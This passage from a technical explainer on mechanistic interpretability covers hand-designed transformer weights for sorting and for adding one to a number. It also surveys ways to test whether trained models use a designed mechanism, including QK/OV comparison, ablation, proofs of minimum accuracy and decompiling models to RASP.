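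The basic sorter has two layers, and the second MLP does nothing. Lindner and colleagues give the width of a simpler program, which computes the fraction of tokens so far that are an x. With four possible letters, its residual stream has 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input, including the positions, the start token and a constant, and two hold computed results. A sorter has to store each item's value, position and rank as well as the output, so with one-hot codes its width is roughly twice the sum of the vocabulary size and the maximum length.

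### What happened under compression

Trained models usually pack information more tightly than compiled ones, so Lindner and colleagues tried to compress their compiled models. They added one matrix through which every component reads from and writes to a narrower residual stream. They froze all the other weights and trained this matrix so that the compressed model would reproduce the compiled model's final output and its output at every layer.

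The program that computes the fraction of x's worked about as well with 6 dimensions as with the original 14. In a version with 8 dimensions, the matrix dropped the entries for the other letters, which don't affect the answer. It mostly kept separate directions for the entry that marks an x and for the two computed results, while the codes for the positions overlapped.

The sorter for distinct values reached almost perfect accuracy after compression, but its layer outputs no longer matched those of the compiled model. Their average cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, stayed at around 0.8. Lindner and colleagues traced the mismatch to how the two models store each item's rank. The compiled model uses a one-hot vector, but the compressed model seems to use a single number. The compressed model probably still computes each item's rank and uses it to move the item.

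This happened even though training could change only one matrix and penalised every departure from the original layer outputs. Ordinary training has neither constraint, so high accuracy is weak evidence that a trained sorter works like a designed one. The result also makes compressed models less useful for testing interpretability methods, because the program may no longer describe what the model does.

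### Sorting in a standard architecture

Tracr's models have no layer normalisation, and its sorter uses bidirectional attention. In Leviathan, the sorter that places numbers at ever-halving distances along an arc runs on a decoder with causal masking and layer normalisation. Its embeddings are also tied, so the same matrix turns tokens into vectors and vectors into logits. Each of these three features makes the weights harder to set by hand.

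Causal masking rules out the RASP program in its original form, because each item's count would miss any smaller items that come after it. For [5, 2, 5, 1], the ranks would be 0, 0, 2 and 0, so three items would be assigned to the first place. Leviathan's sorter writes its output after the list, where every position can attend to all the items, but the model has to run once for each number it writes.

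**Layer normalisation** subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. In two dimensions, this turns every vector with unequal entries into either (1, −1) or (−1, 1). For example, (5, 3) and (90, 10) both become (1, −1). An arc of 28 points would therefore collapse to two. In three dimensions, the results lie on a circle of radius √3, which has ample room for 28 distinct points. Leviathan places the points on this circle from the start, so normalisation doesn't move them.

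More generally, layer normalisation leaves a vector of d entries unchanged if the entries add up to 0 and their squares add up to d. Joining two such vectors end to end gives another vector with this property, so the sorter can combine a number's own point and its query point into one six-dimensional embedding.

Tied embeddings strengthen the direct path's bias towards repeating the current token, because the output matrix contains the same vector that the token added to the residual stream. They also prevent the model from removing this bias by embedding tokens in one half of the stream and reading logits from the other.

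Leviathan describes two ways to remove the old token. In "proper cleanup", a head attends to its own position and subtracts the old token. This usually requires an extra head, unless an existing head already attends to its own position. The sorter instead uses "messy cleanup", in which a factor of 10²⁰ in the value weights makes the attention output far larger than the old token. The final layer normalisation then scales the total back to its usual size, which makes the old token's share negligible.

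Tied embeddings also make it easier to output the number the head attends to, because the head can pass on that number's embedding without changing its direction. All the embeddings have the same length, so this one has a larger dot product with itself than with any other, and the model outputs that number.

The finished sorter has 166 non-zero parameters, only 18 of which are outside the embedding table. The query and key matrices have three each, and the value and output matrices have six each.

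Leviathan's introduction says that an optimisation process is unlikely to arrive at some of the book's programs, but doesn't say which ones. The sorter seems a strong candidate. Leviathan calls it highly unstable, and it depends on distances that halve with every number and on factors of 10²⁰. Training would be unlikely to produce either, since a wider model could sort without them. Leviathan also says that many of the difficulties disappear in larger transformers, and that much of the work goes into overcoming features meant to help training. For example, residual connections help gradients flow, but they also keep old information that the designer has to remove.

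### How these weights differ from trained ones

The most visible difference is sparsity. In Leviathan's sorter, 126 of the 144 entries in the head's four matrices are zero. But this sparsity depends partly on the choice of coordinates. In a model without layer normalisation, such as Tracr's, rotating the whole residual stream and adjusting every matrix to match removes most of the zeros without changing the model's outputs. The QK and OV circuits also stay the same, because the rotation cancels out when the matrices are multiplied. They are therefore a fairer basis than the raw weights for comparing a designed model with a trained one.

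Rotation doesn't remove the one-hot codes, because vectors at right angles stay at right angles when rotated together. Tracr reserves a subspace for each variable, even in layers that never use that variable, whereas Lindner and colleagues expect trained models to reuse dimensions for several features.

Extreme attention scores also remain after a rotation. Tracr needs them because a head following a RASP selector either selects a token or ignores it, and gives equal weight to every token it selects. A single selector therefore can't express the k-th-element method, in which the start token gets k + ½ times as much attention as each number. It also can't express the next-larger method with a gentle slope, in which the head gives the right number the most attention but not all of it. Lindner and colleagues add that parts of real language models often make some tokens only a little more or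 less likely, which RASP can't represent.

An interpretability method could succeed on a compiled model only because the model's variables are neatly separated. Lindner and colleagues therefore regard such tests as a minimum that a method should pass, not proof that it works on trained models.

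## How can a transformer add one to a number?

Adding one can require a transformer to output a number that isn't in its input, so it can't just copy the input numbers into a new order, as it can when sorting.

### Whole numbers as tokens

If every number from 0 to N − 1 has its own token, a model with no layers can add one. With one-hot embeddings, W_E is the identity matrix. W_U has a 1 in row t + 1 of each column t except the last, and 0 elsewhere. The last column is all zeros because N − 1 has no successor in the vocabulary. The direct path is then a copying table shifted by one row. For example, the input 41 gives 42 a logit of 1 and every other number a logit of 0.

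Two dimensions are enough if the numbers lie on a circle. The embedding of number t is at the angle 2πt/N, and the unembedding vector of output u is at the angle 2π(u − 1)/N. The logit for u is the cosine of the difference, 2π(t + 1 − u)/N, which is largest when u = t + 1. As on a clock, 0 comes after N − 1. The drawback is that the correct logit exceeds its neighbours by only about 2π²/N², which is 0.00002 for 1,000 numbers.

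If the embeddings are tied, the output matrix can't hold the shift, so a layer has to rotate the vector instead. Leviathan calls an encoding "linearly shiftable" if a single matrix moves every number by the same step, and uses this property to let a head attend a fixed number of places back. A circle has this property because one rotation moves every point by the same angle. *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning for Hypergraphs with Looped Transformers* (2025) uses it to advance a pointer by one position. In the layer that does this, all the attention weights are zero, and the MLP applies the rotation to the pointer's sine and cosine.

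In the tutorial *From Zero to (Mechanistic) Interpretability*, a one-layer model learns to reverse a list and add one to each entry modulo 4. With no carries, this addition only permutes four tokens, so the OV circuit of the head that fetches each entry could do it alone. The trained model does use its MLP for the addition, but the MLP isn't necessary, although the tutorial treats the addition as a non-linear step that needs it.

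### Finding the carry

If each digit is a token, ten embeddings are enough for numbers of any size, but a digit's new value now depends on the digits below it. The carry reaches a digit only if all the lower digits are 9. A single head can test this by attending to any lower digit other than 9, or to a start token if there is none.

Take a bidirectional model with the start token before the number, and let h be a positive number. For the query at a given digit, the scores are

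- 0 for a lower digit other than 9
- −h for the start token
- −2h for a lower 9, or for a digit other than 9 at the same or a higher place
- −4h for a 9 at the same or a higher place.

These scores are easy to build because failing each condition subtracts 2h independently of the other. One part of the score depends on the key's digit and the other on the two places. Tracr couldn't express the "or" in the sorting program this way, but an "and" works because a key that fails either condition scores below the start token.

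The head's value is 1 at the start token and 0 at every digit, so its output c is the start token's share of the attention. With a large h, c is practically 0 if any lower digit is not 9, and practically 1 otherwise. The units digit needs no special treatment. It has no lower digits, so the head attends to the start token, and the resulting 1 is the 1 that the model adds to the number.

*Transformers as Transducers* (Strobl, Angluin and colleagues, 2024) gives a program for the binary version in B-RASP, a variant of RASP in which each attention operation picks a single position. The number is written with its highest bit first, and the program searches for a 0 to the right of each bit. If it finds one, the carry is false. If not, the carry defaults to true and the bit flips. This default serves the same purpose as the start token. For 01011, the carry is true at the last three bits, so the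 output is 01100.

B-RASP picks the rightmost 0, but adding one doesn't depend on which 0 the program finds. The softmax head above can therefore spread its attention over several lower digits, since all of them are 0. When adding two numbers, however, a pair of digits that sums to 9 passes on whatever carry it receives, a larger sum always produces a carry, and a smaller sum never does. The carry into a place therefore depends on the nearest lower pair whose sum is not 9, and a head that averaged over all such pairs could get it wrong.

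### Turning a 9 into a 0

Let the embedding of digit d have the number d in one entry and a constant 1 in another. The head adds c to the first entry, which then holds s = d + c. This sum is the new digit unless s is 10. An MLP with one neuron corrects that case by adding −10·ReLU(s − 9) to the same entry. This term is 0 for s up to 9 and −10 for s = 10.

The model reads out the answer using the unembedding vector (2v, −v²) for each output v, as in the narrow sorter that passed on two numbers. With the corrected s, the logit for v is 2vs − v². It is highest at v = s, where it exceeds every other digit's logit by at least 1. Strobl and colleagues prove the same fact as a lemma and use it to make a head attend to one exact position.

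For 0399, the model computes:

| Digit d | Lower digits other than 9 | Carry c | s = d + c | ReLU(s − 9) | Corrected s | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | none | 1 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 9 (tens) | none | 1 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 (units) | none | 1 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, the logits for 3, 4 and 5 are 15, 16 and 15. Without the neuron, s would stay at 10 in the last two rows. The logit for each digit v would then be 20v − v², which is highest for 9, so the model would output 0499.

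Here the direct path is useful. It supplies the digit d, which the head and the neuron then adjust.

The neuron also magnifies errors in the carry. If the start token should get all the attention but gets only 1 − δ of it, a 9 gives s = 10 − δ and a corrected value of 9δ. The model outputs 0 only if 9δ is less than ½, so δ must be below 1/18. In a number with n digits, up to n keys score −2h, and together they get less than 1/18 of the attention if h is greater than ln(17n). For 1,000 digits this is about 9.7, so an h of 10 is enough.

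Designs for adding two or more numbers divide the work in a similar way. In *Position Coupling*, one head adds the digits without carries, a second head supplies the carry signal, and the feed-forward layer combines the two. The construction for adding several numbers in *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count* (2024) uses four heads, two of which also supply a digit sum and a carry signal.

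*ALTA* (2024) includes a compiled program that works through the digits in order, adding one pair per step and keeping the carry in a variable. It uses six attention heads, and its MLP needs at least 884 neurons because the compiler gives each transition rule its own neuron.

### Why a fixed carry vector fails without an MLP

Suppose that a model has no MLP, and that a carry adds the same vector to the logits whatever the digit is. Let f_v(d) be the logit that digit d gives to output v without a carry, and let g_v be the amount that the carry adds to v's logit. Write d′ for the digit after d, so that 0 follows 9. The model must satisfy two inequalities for every d:

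- without a carry, d must beat d′: f_d(d) > f_d′(d)
- with a carry, d′ must beat d: f_d′(d) + g_d′ > f_d(d) + g_d

Adding the two inequalities cancels every f and leaves g_d′ > g_d. The carry must therefore raise the logit of each digit's successor by more than it raises the logit of the digit itself. Going once round the digits, this gives

g₁ > g₀, g₂ > g₁, …, g₉ > g₈, g₀ > g₉.

Both sides of these ten inequalities have the same sum, g₀ + g₁ + … + g₉. Subtracting it from both sides gives 0 > 0, so no such model exists. Wider embeddings or more heads don't help as long as the carry still adds a fixed vector. Nor does a final layer normalisation without a bias term, because it divides all the logits at a position by the same positive number and leaves their order unchanged.

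The design above satisfies the first nine inequalities because g_v is 2v, which increases as v goes from 0 to 9. Only the step from 9 back to 0 fails, and it produced the 0499. A model without the neuron is therefore right for every number that doesn't end in 9, which is 90% of random numbers.

In binary, the inequalities reduce to the contradiction g₁ > g₀ and g₀ > g₁, which is the earlier proof that such a model can't compute XOR.

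### Leviathan's argument about addition

Leviathan implements printing, lookup, search and sorting with attention alone or with no layers, and uses an MLP only for decimal addition. In a section headed "Attention Is Not All You Need", it argues that one attention layer can't add two digits modulo 10. The argument assumes that one head reads the first digit and another reads the second, and it leaves out the residual connection.

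Let xᵢ be the vector that the first head writes for digit i, and yⱼ the vector that the second head writes for digit j. Leviathan first requires xᵢ + yⱼ to depend only on (i + j) mod 10. The digit pairs (1, 0) and (0, 1) must then give the same vector sum, as must (2, 0) and (1, 1), and so on, so raising either digit by one always adds the same vector. Raising a digit by one ten times, with 9 wrapping around to 0, returns it to its starting value, so this vector must be zero, and xᵢ + yⱼ is the same for every pair of digits.

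Leviathan then relaxes the requirement and lets the 19 possible sums, from 0 to 18, have different vectors, which are evenly spaced along a line. For each sum, Leviathan looks for a readout vector whose dot product with that sum's vector is higher than with any other's. The dot product rises or falls steadily along the line, so it can be highest only at one of the ends, and no readout vector picks out a sum in the middle.

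A transformer, however, chooses an output by comparing the logits of different tokens for the same sum. With the unembedding vectors (2v, −v²), the correct token has the highest logit for all 19 points on a line. If the vocabulary had a token for each number from 0 to 18, one attention layer could add two digits. But it can't wrap round at 10 under these assumptions.

The cycle argument proves that part for any readout. Changing the second digit from 0 to 1 adds the same vector to the logits whatever the first digit is, and adding that vector would have to raise the model's answer by one modulo 10. The argument also covers the residual connection, which Leviathan leaves as an unsolved exercise. The residual connection only adds a term that depends on the current token, which is either one of the two digits or a fixed symbol such as =, so the logits are still a sum of one term for each digit.

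Leviathan's own adder avoids the problem by handling each sum as one number. Each head reads one digit and multiplies it by the right power of ten, and the results add up to the complete sum in one entry of the residual stream. An MLP then looks up the digit to write. It has three neurons for every combination of a possible sum and an output place, which together form a spike:

ReLU(x + 1) − 2·ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1)

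This is 1 at x = 0 and 0 at every other whole number. Enough of these spikes, suitably shifted and scaled, can reproduce any function on a finite set of numbers. But the set grows quickly:

| Digits in each number | MLP neurons | Parameters | Share of parameters in the MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 114 | 2,088 | 82.2% |
| 2 | 1,791 | 27,432 | 98.0% |
| 3 | 23,988 | 360,576 | 99.8% |

The values the MLP must distinguish also get closer together. In a version that outputs only the last digit of the sum, the smallest difference between them is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ for three-digit numbers. The incrementer above avoids both problems because it handles each digit separately and needs only one neuron.

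*pen is mightier than the gpu* (2026) describes another hand-built model, which adds two-digit numbers using two attention layers and no MLP. For 17 + 25, the first layer computes 7 + 5 = 12 and the second computes 1 + 2 = 3, both as weighted sums. Python code outside the model then does the wrap and the carry, which aren't weighted sums, and turns 12 and 3 into 42.

### Adding one with attention alone

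The cycle argument no longer applies if the effect of the carry can depend on the digit. Attention allows this because a head can read the digit itself when there is a carry and something else when there isn't. The following design does this with one layer and two heads. It is derived from the definition of attention, not taken from a published model.

The model reads the number with the lowest digit first, after a start token. It uses causal attention, so each digit can attend only to itself, the lower digits and the start token. The model outputs each new digit at the position of the old one. The direct path gives the current digit d a logit of 1.

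Head A's OV circuit adds 2 to the logit of the successor of the digit it attends to. Attending to a 3 raises the logit for 4, and attending to a 9 raises the logit for 0. Attending to the start token adds nothing. When there is a carry, head A should attend to the current digit, so that the successor's logit of 2 exceeds the digit's own logit of 1.

When there is no carry, head A still has to attend to something, so it attends to the lower digits other than 9 and wrongly raises the logits of their successors. A second head, head B, has to cancel this output. It attends to the same digits with the same weights, but its OV circuit subtracts 2 where head A's adds 2. When there is a carry, head B attends to the start token and contributes nothing.

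The attention scores are:

| Key | Head A | Head B |
|---|---|---|
| lower digit other than 9 | 2h | 2h |
| lower 9 | 0 | 0 |
| current digit, if not 9 | h | 0 |
| current digit, if 9 | −h | −2h |
| start token | −2h | h |

Both heads score any digit other than 9 at 2h and a 9 at 0. If the key is the current digit, head A subtracts h from its score and head B subtracts 2h. The digit and the position therefore contribute separately to the score, as in the earlier carry head.

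If the current digit and all lower digits are 9s, head A attends to the lower 9s instead of the current one. This doesn't change the output, because every 9 has the same effect on the logits. If there are no lower digits, the current 9 scores higher than the start token.

Here is how the model adds one to 399 and 395, which it receives as 9, 9, 3 and 5, 9, 3:

| Number | Current digit | Head A attends to | Head B attends to | Logits | Output |
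|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 399 | 9 (units) | itself | start token | 9: 1, 0: 2 | 0 |
| 399 | 9 (tens) | units 9 | start token | 9: 1, 0: 2 | 0 |
| 399 | 3 | itself | start token | 3: 1, 4: 2 | 4 |
| 395 | 5 | itself | start token | 5: 1, 6: 2 | 6 |
| 395 | 9 | 5 | 5 | 9: 1 | 9 |
| 395 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 3: 1 | 3 |

The outputs are 0, 0, 4 and 6, 9, 3, which are 400 and 396 with the lowest digit first. The table rounds off the small amounts of attention that go to other keys. These amounts matter most when there is a long run of 9s, because the combined weight of the 9s grows with the length of the run, but an h of 10 is enough for several thousand digits.

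The closest published result is a general method for replacing MLPs. Huben and Morris (2023) prove in *Attention-Only Transformers and Implementing MLPs with Attention Heads* that one attention head can replace one neuron. The head attends only to its own position, with a score of 0, and to a bias token, with a score of −x. Softmax then gives its own position a weight of σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). If the value there is x and the bias token's value is 0, the output is x·σ(x), which is the SiLU function. The rescaled function SiLU(kx)/k differs from ReLU by at most 0.2785/k.

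Their method also gives an incrementer that uses only attention. The first layer computes s = d + c as before, and a single head in a second layer replaces the neuron. Since s is practically a whole number, the error is smaller than the general bound. With k = 10, it is about 0.00005 when s is 8 or 10, and zero when s is 9. The second head must ignore all other positions, so Huben and Morris use a special mask. They show that large attention weights can imitate this mask, although they expect such weights to train badly.

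Leviathan's claim about a "simple single layer Transformer" is therefore true only for heads whose attention doesn't depend on the digits. When attention does depend on the digits, a single layer can wrap 9 round to 0, as the two-head design does.

### When the answer is longer than the input

All these designs output one digit for each input digit, so they turn 999 into 000. The B-RASP program likewise ignores overflow.

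The simplest solution is to pad the number with a leading zero, so that 0999 becomes 1000. Leviathan's adder does this for every number, so 4 + 2 becomes 04 + 02 and the answer is 006. The bidirectional design can use the start token's position for the extra digit. If the start token has the digit value 0 and counts as the highest place, its output is 1 when all the number's digits are 9, and 0 otherwise.

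In the attention-only design, where the lowest digit comes first, an end token after the number can replace a leading zero. At the end token, the direct path gives a blank output a logit of 1, and the two OV circuits treat 1 as the token's successor. The heads score the end token like any digit other than 9. After 9, 9, 9, head A attends to the end token and gives 1 a logit of 2, so the output is 0, 0, 0, 1. After 9, 9, 3, both heads attend to the 3, their outputs cancel, and the model outputs a blank.

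Strobl and colleagues also let a position output a short string instead of a single symbol. The position of the highest digit could then output 10 if that digit is a 9 and receives a carry.

### Which digit comes first

With bidirectional attention, the order of the digits only changes which positions the construction treats as lower. With causal attention, the order can determine whether a solution exists. Suppose a causal model reads the highest digit first and outputs each new digit at the position of the old one. The inputs 398 and 399 both start with 3, 9, so the model's first two outputs must be the same for both. But the correct answers, 399 and 400, start with different digits, so no causal transformer of any size can get both right. Putting the lowest digit first avoids this problem, because each new digit then depends only on the old digit at its position and the ones before it.

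The order of the bits also matters for much simpler machines. A finite-state machine that reads a binary number from the lowest bit needs only two states to add one, one for a carry and one for no carry. Strobl and colleagues give adding one as an example of a task that such a machine can't do if it reads from the highest bit. After a 0 and a run of 1s, it would have to store the length of the run until it could determine whether to flip all those bits, and a fixed number of states can't represent every possible length.

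If the model writes its answer after the complete input, as in 399 = 400, it can write the digits in either order. Every output position can attend to all the input digits, so the carry head can check the lower ones before the model writes the highest digit. This format requires changing the designs so that the query encodes the place the model is about to write, another head fetches the old digit from that place, and the heads ignore the digits already written. The direct path also becomes a problem again, because the current token is now the previous output.

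When the model writes the lowest digit first, it can also work out the carry from just two tokens. A carry continues from one place to the next exactly when the first place has a 9 in the input and a 0 in the output, because a 9 that received no carry would have stayed a 9. The model therefore never has to check a long run of 9s at once. When it writes the highest digit first, the lower outputs don't exist yet, so it has to check the whole run in a single step.

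*Procedural Pretraining* (2026) and *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) give the usual reason for reversing the digits in addition, which is that carries then move in the same direction as the model writes. This matters for models that pass a carry from digit to digit. The carry head above instead checks all the lower digits in parallel, so a hand-built incrementer can write its answer in either order.

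## How do you test whether a trained model uses the designed mechanism?

Saying that a trained model works like a designed one can mean that it gives the same outputs, uses the same algorithm, or has the same weights.

Comparing outputs is the easiest test, but it gives the least evidence about which mechanism a model uses. The next-larger and k-th-element methods give identical answers on every list of distinct numbers, so accuracy on such lists can't distinguish between them. As Gatmiry and colleagues point out, a sorter can also do very well in training without handling closely spaced numbers reliably, because they are rare in short lists.

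Two models can do exactly the same computation with weights that look unrelated, so most tests check the algorithm rather than the weights. Rotating the residual stream is only one way to change the weights without changing the outputs. For any invertible matrix M, replacing W_Q with M·W_Q and W_K with (M⁻¹)ᵀ·W_K leaves every attention score the same. Reordering the heads in a layer or the neurons in an MLP also preserves the outputs, and 256 neurons can be ordered in more than 10⁵⁰⁶ ways.

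### Different weights, same subspace

In *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, Schiffman (2026) trained three one-layer transformers from different random seeds on sequences built from four possible tokens, where the probability of each token depends only on the token before it. All three models predicted almost as well as possible, but the cosine similarity between their weights was close to zero.

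Schiffman then searched each model's 64-dimensional hidden state for directions that both vary a lot between inputs and strongly affect the output. In each model, removing three such directions reduced accuracy to chance, while removing everything else did not reduce it. The models' three-dimensional subspaces were nearly perpendicular to each other, at angles of 75° to 90°. But after a linear change of coordinates, the activations within them correlated at about 0.99, so the models held the same information along different directions.

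On this task, however, a high correlation was almost inevitable. A good prediction needs only the current token, so a model has to represent the four tokens as four distinct points. If those points don't lie in one plane, a linear map plus a shift can turn them into any other such set of four points. We can therefore infer little from the high correlation about tasks like sorting, which several algorithms can solve.

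Schiffman's second task, addition modulo 53, leaves more room for models to differ. For each of three two-layer models, Schiffman fitted a matrix to the effect of adding one on the important subspace. All three matrices were combinations of rotations, as in the hand-built design, which places the numbers on a circle. But the models used different sets of rotations, so whether they share an algorithm depends on whether its description includes the angles.

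### Attention patterns

The quickest test is to plot which tokens each position attends to. In a next-larger sorter, each number in the answer should attend to the next larger number in the list. The plot doesn't show what the head does with that token, though. When the attention-only incrementer processes the 3 in 395, both of its heads attend to the 5, but their outputs cancel. A plot of either head would make the 5 look like the source of the answer. Plots also cover only the inputs someone chose to examine.

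"Thinking Like Transformers", the paper that introduced RASP, tested whether a transformer can implement its sorting program by using the program's attention patterns as training targets. The training loss added the squared difference between the model's attention weights and the program's to the usual loss. With an alphabet of 52 symbols, the trained sorter had attention patterns similar to the program's and got 99.0% of output tokens right.

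This shows that training can produce such patterns when the loss includes a penalty that favors them, but the team's other experiments suggest that it doesn't find them without one. Their best sorter of the same size trained without the penalty got 99.96% of tokens right with an alphabet of 100, but its attention didn't match the program. The penalty applied only to attention, so this doesn't show how the MLP turns the first head's output into ranks.

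### QK and OV tables

The QK and OV circuits cover all tokens at once, and they show both where a head attends and what it copies. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) compared these circuits with an ideal in 151 trained models. Each model had one layer, one head and no MLP. The models had to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63, and they averaged 99.92% accuracy.

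The ideal works like the three-token example near the start, which attends most to the largest number and copies it. The trained models come close:

- **QK circuit:** One pattern, in which the score rises with the key whatever the query is, was about 620 times as strong as the next. Each step up in the key added 1.236 to the score on average, which multiplies the attention by about 3.44.
- **OV circuit:** The diagonal entry was the largest in its row for every number above about 6. Copying is therefore in doubt only when all four numbers are 6 or less, which happens in about one list in 7,000.
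- **Direct path:** Its entries averaged about 2.5, while the OV circuit's diagonal entries were about 22 above the others.

The comparison has to allow for differences that don't matter. For example, a trained sorter with a different slope from the designed one may still use the next-larger method, but the order of the scores in each row has to match. There is no fixed size below which an unexplained entry is safe to ignore, since many small entries can add up. If a model has an MLP, the OV circuit doesn't give the head's full effect on the output.

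### Ablation

Ablation tests whether the model depends on a particular part. Gross and colleagues set the part of the QK circuit that depends on position to zero, and average accuracy barely changed, from 99.92% to 99.93%. This supports their interpretation that the model's output doesn't depend on the order of the list.

When an ablation causes damage, the result is harder to interpret because the replacement value may be one that the rest of the model doesn't normally receive. The damage may then come from that value rather than from the loss of information.

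When an ablation causes no damage, the model may have a backup. Schiffman trained the modular-addition models for ten times as long, with a constant pressure towards small weights. About the same number of dimensions was enough for the task, but many more had to be removed before accuracy fell to chance. Schiffman saw something similar in six language models that had to choose which of two names correctly completed a sentence. A subspace of 7 to 21 dimensions at the last token was enough for the task, and reversing it made the models pick the other name, but removing it left their choices largely unchanged.

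### Forcing the attention

You can test whether a head works as designed by overriding its attention weights and checking whether the output changes as the design predicts. This is more informative than ablation, which can show that a head matters but not what it does.

Suppose that a model is sorting [7, 2, 5] and has just written 2, so it should write 5 next. Forcing all of the head's attention onto the 7 should make a next-larger model write 7, because the head copies whatever it attends to. In a model that uses the k-th-element method, attending only to the 7 adds min(0, 7 − x) to the logit of each output x. This is 0 for every number up to 7, so the head doesn't make 7 more likely than any smaller number.

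This test covers only what happens after the attention step, so a model could pass it and still set its attention in a way the design doesn't predict. The test also puts all the attention on one token, which may never happen when the model runs normally.

### Predicting mistakes

You can also check, without access to the weights, whether a trained model makes errors on the inputs where the design would. For example, if you start the answer to [7, 2, 5] with 5 instead of 2, a model that picks the next larger number should continue with 7, while one that picks the k-th smallest number at position k should write 5 again.

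The measurements by Gross and colleagues allow a more precise prediction. In their models, a number gets about 3.44 times as much attention as the number one below it. If a list has one 40 and three 39s, the 40 should get 53% of the attention and the 39s together 47%. If the explanation is right, the models should have some of their smallest margins between right and wrong answers on lists like this. A fourth 39 would give the 39s more attention in total than the 40, but these models only have room for four numbers. By the condition for repeated values, three copies require a slope above ln 3, or about 1.10, so the learned slope of 1.236 is only a little steeper than necessary.

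Such predictions are most useful when rival explanations imply different results. The next-larger method fails on lists with repeats, but many other methods could also fail on them in a model trained without repeats, so this failure does little to show which method the model uses.

### Building a new model from the hypothesis

Another test is to write the hypothesis into the weights of a new model and compare that model with the trained one. *Embedding and Transformer Synthesis* (Goldstein, 2023) did this for a classifier rather than a sorter. The trained model had one layer with eight heads and an MLP. It learned a complicated rule that labels each pair of numbers from 0 to 112 as 0 or 1.

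Goldstein hypothesized that the model stores cutoffs for each x and compares y with them. For instance, when x is 40, the label is 0 for y up to 64 and 1 from 65 on, so the cutoff is 64.5. Goldstein implemented this method in a transformer with two heads and a 30-dimensional residual stream, which labels every pair correctly.

Building it exposed a gap in the hypothesis. Some values of x have more than one cutoff, and the original scheme for combining the cutoffs got some pairs wrong. Goldstein had to distinguish cutoffs that have another cutoff beyond them from those that have only the end of the range beyond them.

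If a built model gets every label right, the hypothesis behind it is complete enough to do the task, but the trained model may still do it differently. To compare their internals, Goldstein trained a linear classifier on each model to predict its output from the residual stream between the attention and the MLP. The classifier was right 85.2% of the time for the trained model and 75.5% for the built one, which suggests that the built model does more of the computation in its MLP. After Goldstein changed how the built model combines x and y, its figure rose to 84.0%, but Goldstein still ended up slightly less confident in the hypothesis. This caution seems right, because Goldstein made the change after seeing the mismatch, and two quite different representations can give a linear classifier the same accuracy.

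The built model makes no errors, while the trained one makes them near the boundaries between labels. Goldstein suspected that the trained model's embedding of y doesn't rise steadily with y, and tested this by adding random noise to the built model's embedding of y. But a small amount of noise can change the label only when y is close to a boundary, and the same is true of most other kinds of imprecision, so errors near the boundaries can't confirm this cause. It would be stronger evidence if the noisy built model and the trained model failed on the same pairs.

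### Proving a minimum accuracy

All of these tests rely on someone judging whether the match is good enough. Gross and colleagues instead use their explanation of a model to prove a lower bound on its accuracy, assuming the worst case for everything the explanation leaves out.

The most direct proof of the model's accuracy is to run it on all 64⁴ lists, about 17 million. This gives the exact figure but uses no understanding of how the model works.

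A shorter proof uses the fact that the model consists only of a QK circuit, an OV circuit and a direct path. Suppose the largest number is m, the last number is q, and the other two are a and b. Ignoring positions, the margin is the logit of m minus the logit of some wrong answer. Multiplying the margin by the softmax's denominator keeps its sign and turns it into a sum with one term for each number in the list. The sum for m, a, b, q is then the average of the sums for m, a, a, q and m, b, b, q, so if the model is right on both of those lists, it is also right on the mixed one. The proof therefore needs to check only lists with at most three different numbers, and it assumes the worst case for their order. This takes about four million times less computation and proves an average accuracy of at least 95.3%.

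Even shorter proofs use more of the explanation, such as the fact that much smaller numbers get little attention. The best of these proves only that accuracy is at least 70.2%, although the models' true accuracy is unchanged. The bound is lower partly because the explanation is incomplete. Among proofs that treat the QK circuit as a single pattern, the bounds tended to be better for models whose QK circuit was close to a single pattern.

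A correct explanation can still give a weak bound. When Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix behind the QK circuit separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the bound became useless. In practice, the small errors don't all add up in the same direction, but a proof can't rely on this without justification. The problem is likely to get worse in models with more layers.

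### Turning a trained model back into a program

The tests described so far need a starting hypothesis. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues instead extract a program from the trained model (*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, 2026). People can then compare that program with a design.

The first step is to rewrite the whole model as a program in a variant of RASP that uses softmax attention. Each route through the model gets its own variable, expressed in tokens or positions wherever possible. In the first layer, for example, each head's attention scores become the sum of four tables, because the query and the key can each be a token or a position. The rewriting is exact if a linear operation can replace each layer normalisation. But the number of lines in the program grows exponentially with the number of layers. A one-layer model with four heads gives 56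 lines, and a four-layer model gives about 16 million.

Huang and colleagues then prune the program. Each connection gets a gate, and when a gate closes, a learned constant replaces whatever passed through it. Training closes as many gates as possible while keeping the outputs close to the original model's. In practice, they start with large groups of connections, so they never write out all 16 million lines. The two models just mentioned both find the most frequent letter in a string, and pruning reduces them to the same three-line program.

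Finally, they try to replace the remaining tables and MLPs with simple ready-made operations, such as "attend where the key equals the query". This works for about a third of the attention tables and a fifth of the MLPs, and people have to interpret the rest.

Huang and colleagues count a program as a success if its answer matches the model's, token for token, on at least 90% of inputs. They trained models on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on up to 150. The 11 algorithmic tasks included sorting, counting, several kinds of copying, and finding the most common symbol. At least one model generalised to longer inputs on eight of these tasks, and the method produced a program for all eight. It failed on the other three, which were parity, binary addition and copying strings with repeats. Huang and colleagues also tried 17 formal languages, in which the model has to predict which symbols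 may come next. The method succeeded for 9 of the 14 languages on which models generalised, and for none of the other three.

The sorter has one layer, one head and an MLP, and its program closely resembles the next-larger method. The head attends mainly to numbers slightly larger than the last one written, and the MLP picks the one with the most attention. After the largest number is written, the attention spreads out, which causes the MLP to end the list. The hand-built sorter's attention also spreads out at that point, but its design doesn't use this.

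The pruned program agrees with the model on only 95% of lists, and the final simplified version on 90%. The model sorts nearly all lists correctly, even long ones, so the program must leave out part of what the model does. People also had to work out what the attention does by reading a large learned table, because no ready-made operation could replace the table.

To see how much depends on the random seed, Huang and colleagues trained ten models for each of the eight tasks:

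| Task | Models that generalised | Models with a successful program |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting | 10 | 10 |
| Most frequent letter | 10 | 10 |
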